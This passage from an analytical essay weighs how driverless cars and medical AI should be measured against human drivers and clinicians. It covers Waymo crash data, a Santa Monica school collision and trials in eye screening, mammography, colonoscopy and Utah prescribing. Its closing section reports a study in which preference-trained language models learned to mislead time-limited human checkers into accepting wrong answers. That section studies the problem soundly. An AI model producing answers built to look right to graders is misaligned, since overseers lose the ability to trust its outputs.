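With invented values of *a* = 0.5 seconds and *b* = 0.6, NIEON would respond after 0.62 seconds to a danger that ramps up in 0.2 seconds, and after 1.7 seconds to one that ramps up in 2 seconds.

Lowering *a* makes NIEON respond faster in every situation, much like choosing a person with quicker reactions from the population. Waymo uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users than for conflicts with vehicles, so its cars face a harder test in those conflicts. But Waymo chooses the values, so it decides how demanding its own test is.

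NIEON models how a driver reacts once a conflict has begun. It starts at the same speed as the car under test, so it cannot show whether a sensible person would have slowed down earlier.

### The UN and British rules

At its session of 22–26 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving, which the database GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as regulation number 185. The regulation's general standard is the competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must also have an audited system for managing safety, prove that their simulators are credible, record data in the car and keep monitoring its performance after release.

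Sources differ on when the regulation takes effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an expected date about a month after the vote, while a British government document published shortly before the vote gave early 2027. The British date is more plausible because governments normally have six months to object to a new binding UN regulation.

Britain had been arguing about the same standard for years. In a joint review, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, put forward three options. A self-driving car could be:

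- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault;
- safer overall than the average human driver.

Everyone who responded agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. In 2022 the commissions recommended leaving the choice of standard to the transport secretary. The government of the day then proposed the standard of a competent and careful driver, which 56 per cent of respondents supported and 39 per cent opposed. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the cars could reach this one or that it would reduce collisions.

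The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer overall. The government's June 2026 consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes draft principles that set the bar at the minimum the Act allows.

The consultation gives several reasons for not setting the bar above a careful and competent driver. Nobody has defined a higher standard that a regulator could measure. When people described how a better-than-careful driver would behave, they mostly listed things a careful driver already does. A higher British bar would also add to the UN requirements, which would probably delay cars that might save lives. One respondent to an earlier call for evidence worried that people would drive more aggressively around cars they found too cautious.

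The argument about measurement is weaker than it looks, since the consultation admits that no clear definition of "careful and competent" emerged either. It proposes testing for behaviour, such as spotting hazards early, obeying traffic law and adapting to the weather. Two British agencies have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use on people for use on automated cars. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, defines a careful and competent driver more concretely, as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

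Some people had asked for a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government declined, partly because no company runs driverless cars at scale in Britain, so there would be too little data to check whether cars met it. Collision figures also only become available after the decision they are supposed to inform.

The draft restricts how a company may use human data. Any comparison should use data from similar places and from British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, so a company could not satisfy that principle just by showing that its cars are safer than the average driver in Phoenix.

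### Ten times safer, and never worse

Families for Safe Streets, an American organisation of people whose relatives were killed or badly hurt in traffic, wants a much higher bar. Its June 2026 framework would allow full commercial service only if a system was at least ten times safer than human drivers on average and no worse than them in any operating domain. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), a newsletter article whose author contributed to the framework, explains and largely supports this "Gain and Guard Rule".

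The rule has a second half because an average can hide a dangerous weakness. Imagine a system that does 98 per cent of its driving on easy roads, crashing at one-twentieth of the human rate, and the other 2 per cent on wet nights, crashing at two and a half times the human rate. If people crash equally often in both conditions, the system's overall crash rate is 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 2.5, or about one-tenth of the human rate. Passengers who travel on wet nights would still be safer with a human driver.

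The framework would also require systems to show that they detect pedestrians equally well regardless of skin colour, age, body type or mobility aid. A company that fell short of the tenfold standard could still run supervised pilots, for example at two and then four times the safety of human drivers.

### A collision outside a school

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was empty. It turned left and drove past five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went round its front and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her with its front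 right corner. She got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that its car had slowed to under 6 mph before it hit a pedestrian, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo presented the difference as evidence of the car's safety benefit.

That difference comes from a very short delay. The distance a car needs to brake from speed *v*₀ to speed *v*₁ is

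(*v*₀² − *v*₁²) / 2*d*

where *d* is the rate of braking. At 8 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.2 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 takes 1.2. If both brake equally hard, the model human starts braking 2 metres later, which at 17 mph is about a quarter of a second. The reaction was worth having, because an impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6.

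The same formula shows how much the car's initial speed mattered. If a car can slow from 17 to 6 mph in a given distance, it can stop in that distance from √(17² − 6²), or 15.9 mph, whatever its braking rate. So by Waymo's own figures, the car would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been going 15 mph when she appeared at the same distance. The slower-reacting human would have had to be going about 12 mph to stop in time.

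Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar objection without calculations. He told Axios' *Robot vs. human* that young drivers have faster reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. He argued that a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the confusion of a school drop-off beforehand, or taken another route, and would never have needed an emergency stop.

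The collision happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. A car at a steady 17 mph covers that distance in 1.6 seconds, and Newton (2026), in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, infers that the Waymo car was probably breaking the lower limit moments before. That is possible, but the NTSB has not published the car's speed in the 15 mph zone, and the car had recently turned from a stop sign and may have been gathering speed.

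| Bar | What decides this case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | Whether a typical driver, who may be distracted, would have hit her harder | Probably passes |
| Attentive driver (NIEON) | Speed at impact, starting from 17 mph | Passes, at under 6 mph against 14 |
| Careful and competent driver | Whether such a driver would already have been slower | Probably fails |
| Ten times safer than people | The crash rate over millions of miles | One crash cannot decide |

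The third verdict depends on the information available to the car. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A queue of cars at a school at half past eight is a strong sign that a child may get out of one.

Five days after the crash, NHTSA began investigating whether the car had shown "appropriate caution" so close to a school. That test is closer to the careful driver's standard than to NIEON's. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB appears to have published a conclusion, and in early September 2026 the NTSB still listed every aspect of the crash as under investigation.

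### Can anyone define careful driving in advance?

Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) uses the Santa Monica crash to test the case for a stricter bar. The author sympathises with holding robotaxis to the standard of bus and taxi drivers, who also carry paying passengers, but sees two serious difficulties.

Holding self-driving cars to the standard of a reasonable driver raises two problems. The first is hindsight. Courts usually decide what a reasonable driver would have done after something has gone wrong, but a programmer needs to know beforehand. If every crash counts as proof that the car should have been more careful, no car can ever be cleared of fault. The second is that a company's explanations can become rules and then grounds for lawsuits. A cautious company might respond by keeping its cars away from busy streets, where passengers need them most.

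Hindsight is a weak defence here, as the author accepts, because the signs of danger were visible before the girl moved. The second difficulty is harder to answer. The author proposes fixed requirements for places where dangers are easy to describe in advance, such as school zones at opening time and construction sites. Elsewhere, companies would disclose what the car perceived and did, and regulators would state beforehand that a bad outcome alone does not mean the car was at fault.

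A fixed requirement for school zones would also fill the gap in NIEON. Waymo could keep its reaction test and add a separate limit on the car's speed when the test begins.

### What the crash records show

The largest record of driverless cars is Waymo's, which compares them with average drivers over some 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas. Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than average drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent, which implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,026. The reduction was 93 per cent for crashes with pedestrians, 86 per cent with cyclists and 82 per cent with motorcyclists.

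Those are the company's own calculations, so the IIHS study is a valuable check on them. For 2021 to 2024, *Rise of the machines* found 1.28 crashes per million miles for driverless Waymos and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was between 25 and 40 per cent of the human rate (95 per cent confidence interval).

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | People, injury crashes per million miles |
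|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 0 | 1.42 |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.28 | 1.49 |

In Austin, Waymo looks slightly worse than human drivers, but that figure comes from two crashes. Its advantage for all crashes is 35 per cent in San Francisco and 76 per cent in Phoenix. For injury crashes the two cities are much closer, with 76 per cent in San Francisco and 81 per cent in Phoenix. Some of the difference may therefore come from how people report minor damage. The threshold at which drivers must report a crash is $300 of damage in Arizona and $1,000 in California.

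The cities also account for different shares of Waymo's miles than of human miles, which could have distorted the total. But weighting the human rates by where Waymo's cars drove only changes the overall advantage from 68 to 67 per cent.

Differences between roads are harder to account for. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. None happened where the limit was above 45 mph, compared with about 20 per cent for human drivers. This suggests that Waymo's cars did more of their driving on slow streets, where crashes tend to be milder. But these are shares of crashes, and calculating crash rates would require the mileage for each type of road. The study excluded freeways because driverless Waymos did not yet use them, so it provides no evidence about the freeway driving that later got the company into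 trouble in California.

Empty cars affect the injury figures. In 31 of the 64 crashes, the Waymo had no occupants who could be injured, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one. Having fewer people at risk benefits the public, but it is not evidence of better driving, and more empty cars on the road could mean more traffic and more crashes.

Crash counts also miss bad driving that doesn't cause a crash. Ahmed Banafa of San José State University made this complaint in ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), pointing to a traffic jam that Waymos had helped cause on the Fourth of July. Such a study would also miss cars illegally passing school buses.

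These findings don't carry over to other companies. Waymo was the only company in the study that published its driverless mileage. The researchers counted 41 driverless crashes involving Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operations in 2023, but could not calculate a crash rate without its mileage. According to Electrek, Tesla had driven only 380,000 miles without supervision by July 2026. An average driver would expect one or two police-reportable crashes over that distance, too few to tell a good system from a bad one.

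### Does Waymo already meet the tenfold rule?

Changing Lanes argues that ten times safer is a reasonable demand because Waymo seems to have got there. That depends on which crashes count.

| Measure | Reduction against average drivers | Times safer |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crashes (*Rise of the machines*) | 68% | 3.2 |
| Injury-causing crashes (Waymo) | 82% | 5.6 |
| Injury-causing crashes with cyclists (Waymo) | 86% | 7.1 |
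| Injury-causing crashes with pedestrians (Waymo) | 93% | 14 |
| Crashes with serious injury or worse (Waymo) | 95% | 20 |

The rule requires a tenfold reduction in deaths, injuries and crashes. On these figures, Waymo easily passes for serious injuries but fails for crashes and for injuries overall. More mileage may not help, because in many of the remaining crashes someone else hits the Waymo, and better driving can prevent only some of those. A regulator that adopted the rule as written might find that no company could pass it, though Waymo has apparently already met a version that counts only serious crashes.

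### How many miles are enough?

Deaths matter most and are the hardest outcome to measure, because even average drivers rarely kill anyone. American roads see roughly one death per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet had the same death rate *r*, its chance of driving *m* miles without a death would be

e^(−*rm*)

To be reasonably sure that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, a tester wants a result that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would produce no more than 5 per cent of the time. If *r* is the human death rate per mile and *m* is the number of miles the fleet drives without a death, *rm* must be at least 3, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. People cause about one death per 100 million miles, so the fleet must drive 300 million miles without a death. To show that the fleet is ten times better, the tester must rule out a rate of one death per billion miles, which takes 3 billion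 miles without a death.

One death during the test raises the first figure from 300 million to about 474 million miles, and a second raises it to 630 million.

A good system can easily fail a test that requires 3 billion miles without a death. A fleet exactly ten times safer than human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, and would have only a 5 per cent chance of none. It would have to be a hundred times safer than human drivers to have a 74 per cent chance of passing. Waymo added about 12 million miles a month between the end of 2024 and June 2026. At that pace, 3 billion miles would take about twenty years, although a growing fleet would cover the distance sooner.

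*Rise of the machines* shows that having no fatal crashes can be weak evidence of safety over shorter distances. Driverless Waymos had none in 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same places were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million miles. At that rate, a fleet of average human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

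Injuries supply evidence much faster. At the human rate of 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, 2 million miles without one would be enough to show "no worse", and 20 million to show "ten times better". But injuries are an imperfect guide to deaths, because a system could avoid low-speed collisions very well and still make a rare mistake at high speed. Software also changes during the test. Waymo had driven tens of millions of miles before an update introduced the fault that made its cars pass stopped school buses.

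The "never worse" half of the tenfold rule is much harder to prove. If a regulator divides a company's service into 20 operating domains and wants proof that the death rate in each is no higher than that of human drivers, the company needs 300 million death-free miles in every domain, or 6 billion in total. Testing each domain separately also makes false alarms likely. If the system is exactly as safe as people in all 20 domains and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, there is a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one.

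Changing Lanes recognises this and suggests judging each domain by injuries, crashes, insurance claims and illegal manoeuvres instead. Regulators would also agree in advance on a common list of domains and the minimum mileage for each. This would stop companies from defining domains to suit their results, and regulators from banning a system everywhere because of chance incidents on a single night.

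### The cost of waiting

A high safety bar also leads to deaths, because people keep driving while companies try to meet it. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, modelled this in 2017. According to Changing Lanes, releasing cars once they were somewhat safer than human drivers saved more lives over thirty years in the model than waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer.

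Traffic kills about 40,000 Americans a year. By a simplified calculation, if driverless cars did a fifth of all driving and were 10 per cent safer than people, they would save 800 lives a year (40,000 × 0.2 × 0.1). Waiting ten years for a better car would therefore lead to 8,000 more deaths, and to more still if experience with early cars would have made later ones safer.

The argument is strong as long as the public tolerates the early cars. A second generation that was 90 per cent safer would save 7,200 lives a year with the same number of cars. If crashes by the first generation caused a backlash that delayed the second by a little over a year, the lives lost to the delay would cancel out the 8,000 saved by the early cars. There is some precedent for such a backlash. *Rise of the machines* notes that single crashes shut down two programmes, Uber's after a test car killed a pedestrian in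 2018 and Cruise's after a car dragged an injured pedestrian.

The calculation therefore depends partly on how safe people want the cars to be. The British consultation summarises two studies of this. A survey by the consultancy DG Cities found that safety was not a priority for many respondents, but that making the cars safer than careful and competent drivers could significantly increase support for them. The transport department commissioned six workshops in three places, where participants gave "careful and competent" moderate support, and more once they understood that it meant better than average. Many found the phrase ambiguous, and one suggested using the advanced driving test.

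This is weak evidence for any particular number. It comes from people in a country where hardly anyone has ridden in a driverless car, and what they say in a workshop may not predict how they would react if one killed a child. But it suggests that "as good as a human" is a poor way to win support, since people take it to mean ordinary driving.

Not everyone thinks regulators should defer to such demands. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents US state highway safety offices, complained in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless but quietly accept the deaths that human drivers cause.

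The staged pilots proposed by Families for Safe Streets are a reasonable compromise. They let moderately safer cars save some lives and collect evidence, while limiting how many people a hidden fault could hurt. They also let newer companies enter the market, whereas a tenfold rule without stages could leave Waymo as the only company allowed to operate.

Some extra caution would not delay the introduction of self-driving cars. A car that drove through a 300-metre school drop-off zone at 15 mph instead of 25 would take 18 seconds longer. Regulators could require the lower speed now, without first deciding how many times safer than human drivers the whole fleet must be.

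## Testing medical AI against clinicians

Medical researchers can often assign patients at random to an AI system or to ordinary care, and decide beforehand what result will count as success. This gives better evidence than crash records, which regulators of self-driving cars mostly have to wait for.

Researchers who test medical AI define success in three main ways. They can set a fixed threshold, such as finding 85 per cent of cases of a disease, which the system must reach however well clinicians do. They can require *non-inferiority*, meaning that the system may do worse than clinicians, but by no more than a margin fixed in advance. Or they can require superiority on patient outcomes, meaning that patients live longer or stay healthier with the system than without it.

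### A pass mark for an eye test

Diabetes can cause diabetic retinopathy, which damages the blood vessels of the retina and can eventually lead to blindness. Doctors can treat it, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. IDx-DR is an AI system that looks for the disease in photographs taken at an ordinary doctor's practice, without a specialist checking its answer.

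*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system on 900 people at ten American practices. Staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training, then took two pictures of each eye. The system reported either whether it had found more than mild disease or that the pictures were too poor to use.

For the answer key, expert photographers took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, and three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them by majority vote. The key therefore contained information the system lacked. A nearly identical version of the system had detected 97 per cent of cases in a laboratory study, where experts graded the same pictures the system analysed.

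The trial measured sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system flagged, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system cleared.

| Measure | Level the trial had to rule out | Preset target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

Both results beat their targets, and in 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made IDx-DR the first diagnostic AI it had authorised to work without a clinician. But the interval for sensitivity extends below the 85 per cent target, so the true figure could be lower. The statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75 per cent. The sensitivity figure also leaves out ten people who had the disease but whose pictures the system could not use. Counting them as misses would lower it to 83 per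 cent, although a clinic would probably send such patients to a specialist.

No clinician examined the same patients for comparison. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists found 33, 34 and 73 per cent of cases, measured against the same grading standard. IDx-DR looks better than any of these, but the figures come from different patients and vary too much to serve as a human baseline.

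A fixed threshold avoids the problem of choosing which clinicians to compare with, but it measures performance only on the disease it was set for. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR gave six of them a negative result. An ophthalmologist examining their eyes for diabetic damage might have noticed the hollow.

Developers still use this kind of test. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) compared a newer system, AEYE-DS, with a reading centre in three studies of more than 1,200 patients.

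### How much worse is "no worse"?

A trial that finds no significant difference between a system and clinicians may be too small to detect one. A non-inferiority trial deals with this by requiring positive evidence that the system is not much worse.

Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points. Clinicians find 80 per cent of cancers in one group of patients, and the system finds 79 per cent in another. If each group contains *n* cancers, the 95 per cent interval for the difference is

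−0.01 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20/*n* + 0.79 × 0.21/*n*)

The system passes if the whole interval lies above −5 points.

| Cancers in each group | Estimated difference | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −1 point | −6.6 to +4.6 points | Fails |
| 1,600 | −1 point | −3.8 to +1.8 points | Passes |

The system is equally accurate in both trials. It fails the smaller one because 400 cancers are too few to rule out a loss of more than 5 points, but this does not show that it is worse than clinicians. It passes the larger one even though its estimated accuracy is below theirs.

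A human floor tested in this way is therefore 5 points below human performance. With about 13,200 cancers in each group, a system that found 76 per cent of them would have a confidence interval of roughly −5 to −3 points for its difference from clinicians. It would be at the edge of passing as non-inferior, and the same trial would show it was worse than clinicians.

The floor can also drop over time. If a hospital adopts a system that finds 76 per cent of cancers and then judges the next system against it, one that finds 72 per cent could pass. Comparing every new system with the original clinicians would prevent this.

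The margin has to reflect what patients get in return. Missing up to 50 more cancers in every 1,000 might be acceptable in a region with no radiologists, where the alternative is no screening, but it would be much harder to justify if the only benefit were lower cost.

Trials can be smaller if clinicians and the system read the same scans. Suppose both read scans of the same 400 cancers, and the clinicians find 22 that the system misses, while the system finds 18 that the clinicians miss. The system's detection rate is still 1 point lower, but the confidence interval depends only on the 40 disagreements and narrows to about −4.1 to +2.1 points, so the system passes. This design can compare readings but not patient outcomes, because each patient receives only one course of care.

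### Breast screening in Sweden

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely replace some of this double reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or to screening supported by AI.

In the study covered by AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also helped radiologists detect cancers. Earlier results showed that reading work fell by 44 per cent and the number of cancers detected rose by 29 per cent, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

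Finding more cancers at screening does not prove that a method misses fewer dangerous ones, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Radiologists missed some of them, and others grew after the scan.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set a margin of 20 per cent, which AI-supported screening narrowly met because the upper end of the interval was below 1.20.

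The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because its data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. AusDoc's headline nonetheless presents the trial's estimate of a 12 per cent reduction as an established effect.

Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5 per cent against 73.8 per cent, while specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, and that about 82 interval cancers followed with AI and 93 without it. AI-supported screening therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers followed.

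Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, so AI may have allowed earlier treatment. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. All of them count as successes when sensitivity is calculated. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues report these differences only descriptively.

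Showing superiority would take a far larger trial. Researchers would need about 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as in MASAI, to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming a fall from 1.76 to 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000. Interval cancers are also only a stand-in for the most important outcomes, death from breast cancer and harsher treatment. MASAI is good evidence that a screening service can save radiologists' time without a large increase in interval cancers, but it does not show that women live longer.

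### Alone or together

MASAI compared two ways of organising a team, not AI alone with a radiologist alone. This is the useful comparison for a screening service that will keep its radiologists.

A system that does worse than clinicians on its own can still improve their work. Suppose a clinician finds 80 per cent of cancers, a system finds 79 per cent, and the hospital follows up anything that either flags. If their misses are independent, together they find 95.8 per cent (1 − 0.20 × 0.21). If the system misses every cancer that the clinician misses, together they find only 80 per cent. False alarms also increase if each wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy patients independently, because together they wrongly flag almost 10 per cent.

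Many randomised trials have compared colonoscopies by doctors with and without AI. Doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, while the AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites an analysis of 44 trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7 per cent of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7 per cent without it. But the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against AI in 2025, because it had too little reliable evidence about AI's effect on cancer and deaths.

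The benefit may be smaller for doctors who already find many adenomas. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* reports a randomised trial in which doctors with AI were non-inferior but not superior to doctors alone. Those with AI found more adenomas in total, but most of the additional ones were tiny, and both groups found about the same number of advanced adenomas. Less experienced doctors benefited more from AI.

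Autonomous eye screening has also had a randomised trial, which focused on screening completion rather than accuracy. According to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, in the ACCESS trial, AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100 per cent. A system slightly less accurate than an ophthalmologist could still prevent blindness in patients who would otherwise miss their eye examination.

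A system's own score may be a poor guide to how well doctors perform with its help. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI's advice did far better than they would have by always following it. With a stronger system, such as the chatbot that outscored doctors using search engines, doctors may overrule it too often.

The right comparison depends on what the hospital plans to change. If it wants to give doctors an AI assistant, it should compare doctors with and without the AI. If it wants the AI to work unsupervised, it should compare the AI with both unaided doctors and doctors who use the AI, because it could choose either of those arrangements instead. A trial with three groups (doctors alone, doctors with the AI, and the AI alone) could show whether the doctor still adds anything.

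### When the clinicians change

Go players improved after studying superhuman programs, but a 2025 study raised the possibility that doctors who get used to AI do worse without it.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021, then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before AI's introduction with those from the three months after it.

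| Period | AI during the procedure | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

After AI was introduced, detection in colonoscopies done without it fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 10.5). Whether the AI appears to help therefore depends on the baseline. Detection with AI was 2.9 points higher than in unaided colonoscopies in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than the same doctors achieved before AI arrived. Neither of these smaller differences is statistically significant.

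Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in the same way, if the doctors in the control groups had grown used to working with it. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

The Polish study cannot establish that AI caused the decline. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres then had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and some other differences, but they had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

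Other details make a loss of skill less certain. The rate fell most at the centre where it started highest, as one would expect if that starting rate had been partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed. The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, so three months with AI would be unlikely to erase their skill. If AI did cause the decline, reduced attention is a more plausible explanation than lost ability.

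Later evidence is more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was withdrawn. The researchers counted the procedures in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
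|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors improved significantly with AI, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it. The trial could still have missed a modest decline, and some of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a study of 4,712 patients at one centre, also found no decline in unaided detection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

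The evidence for deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore weak. Hospitals should still record how well their doctors perform before introducing AI, because they cannot measure this baseline later. A trial should also report how much its control group has already used AI.

### Prescribing in Utah

Utah has begun letting AI systems prescribe under physicians' supervision, which loosens as each system treats more patients. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that a pilot with Doctronic started in December 2025. Doctronic's AI can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, but it cannot issue first prescriptions or renew those for painkillers or attention disorder drugs.

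In Utah's prescription renewal pilot, physicians check the AI's decisions before they take effect for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. *Prescription Refills by AI?* instead gives the initial limit as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug.

In October 2026 Utah went further and allowed an AI from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a report for Becker's Hospital Review, describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. The Utah Office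 of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the pilot to 12 months and bars Nolla from disclaiming legal liability for harm caused by its AI.

Starting with low-risk drugs and close supervision limits the damage from early mistakes. But the reviews are too small to reveal rare dangers. If an AI made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, reviewers would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing no such mistake among the first 100 patients and a 61 per cent chance among the first 500.

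The reviews also measure how often physicians agree with the AI, and according to Drug Topics (2026), such figures from the Doctronic pilot will probably influence later legislation. High agreement can be very weak evidence that the AI is safe. Suppose physicians would approve 980 of 1,000 renewal requests and stop 20 because of a dangerous interaction or an overdue blood test. A program that approved every request would agree with them 98 per cent of the time but catch none of those 20 problems.

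Doctronic has reported that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 cases, but these were urgent-care cases, not renewals. Physicians who see the AI's decision first may also approve it out of habit or haste. As with Watson for Oncology, agreement with physicians cannot show whether patients do better.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that Doctronic rated the possible harm from each disagreement. About three months into the pilot, Doctronic had rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk", and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. A clinician still had to authorise every request at that point, and the office had no robust evidence of benefit.

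Utah could learn more from the same pilots by having some physicians decide without seeing the AI's answer and including test cases with known dangers among the ordinary requests. For renewals, it could randomly assign willing patients to the AI or to their usual clinic, then compare how many run out of medicine, suffer side effects or end up in hospital.

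## Testing systems that outperform their examiners

Utah's pilots rely on physicians who can recognise a bad prescription. Tests that depend on human graders stop working when the system becomes better than its graders.

One problem is that scores bunch together at the top. Suppose one system gets 1 per cent of a certain kind of question wrong and another gets 0.5 per cent wrong. The first makes twice as many mistakes, but on a test of 1,000 such questions their expected scores are 990 and 995, and chance alone typically shifts the gap by about four questions.

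Graders also miss errors, so a worse system can get a higher score. If a system is wrong 10 per cent of the time and graders notice half its mistakes, it appears to be 95 per cent accurate. If a more sophisticated system is wrong 12 per cent of the time but graders notice only a fifth of its mistakes, it appears to be 97.6 per cent accurate.

Training on graders' approval can make wrong answers harder to detect, because it rewards answers that seem right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on human preferences and then had people check their answers under a time limit. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about a text and 18.3 points on programming problems.

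The alternatives all give people something easier to judge than whether a difficult answer is right.

### Proofs that a computer checks

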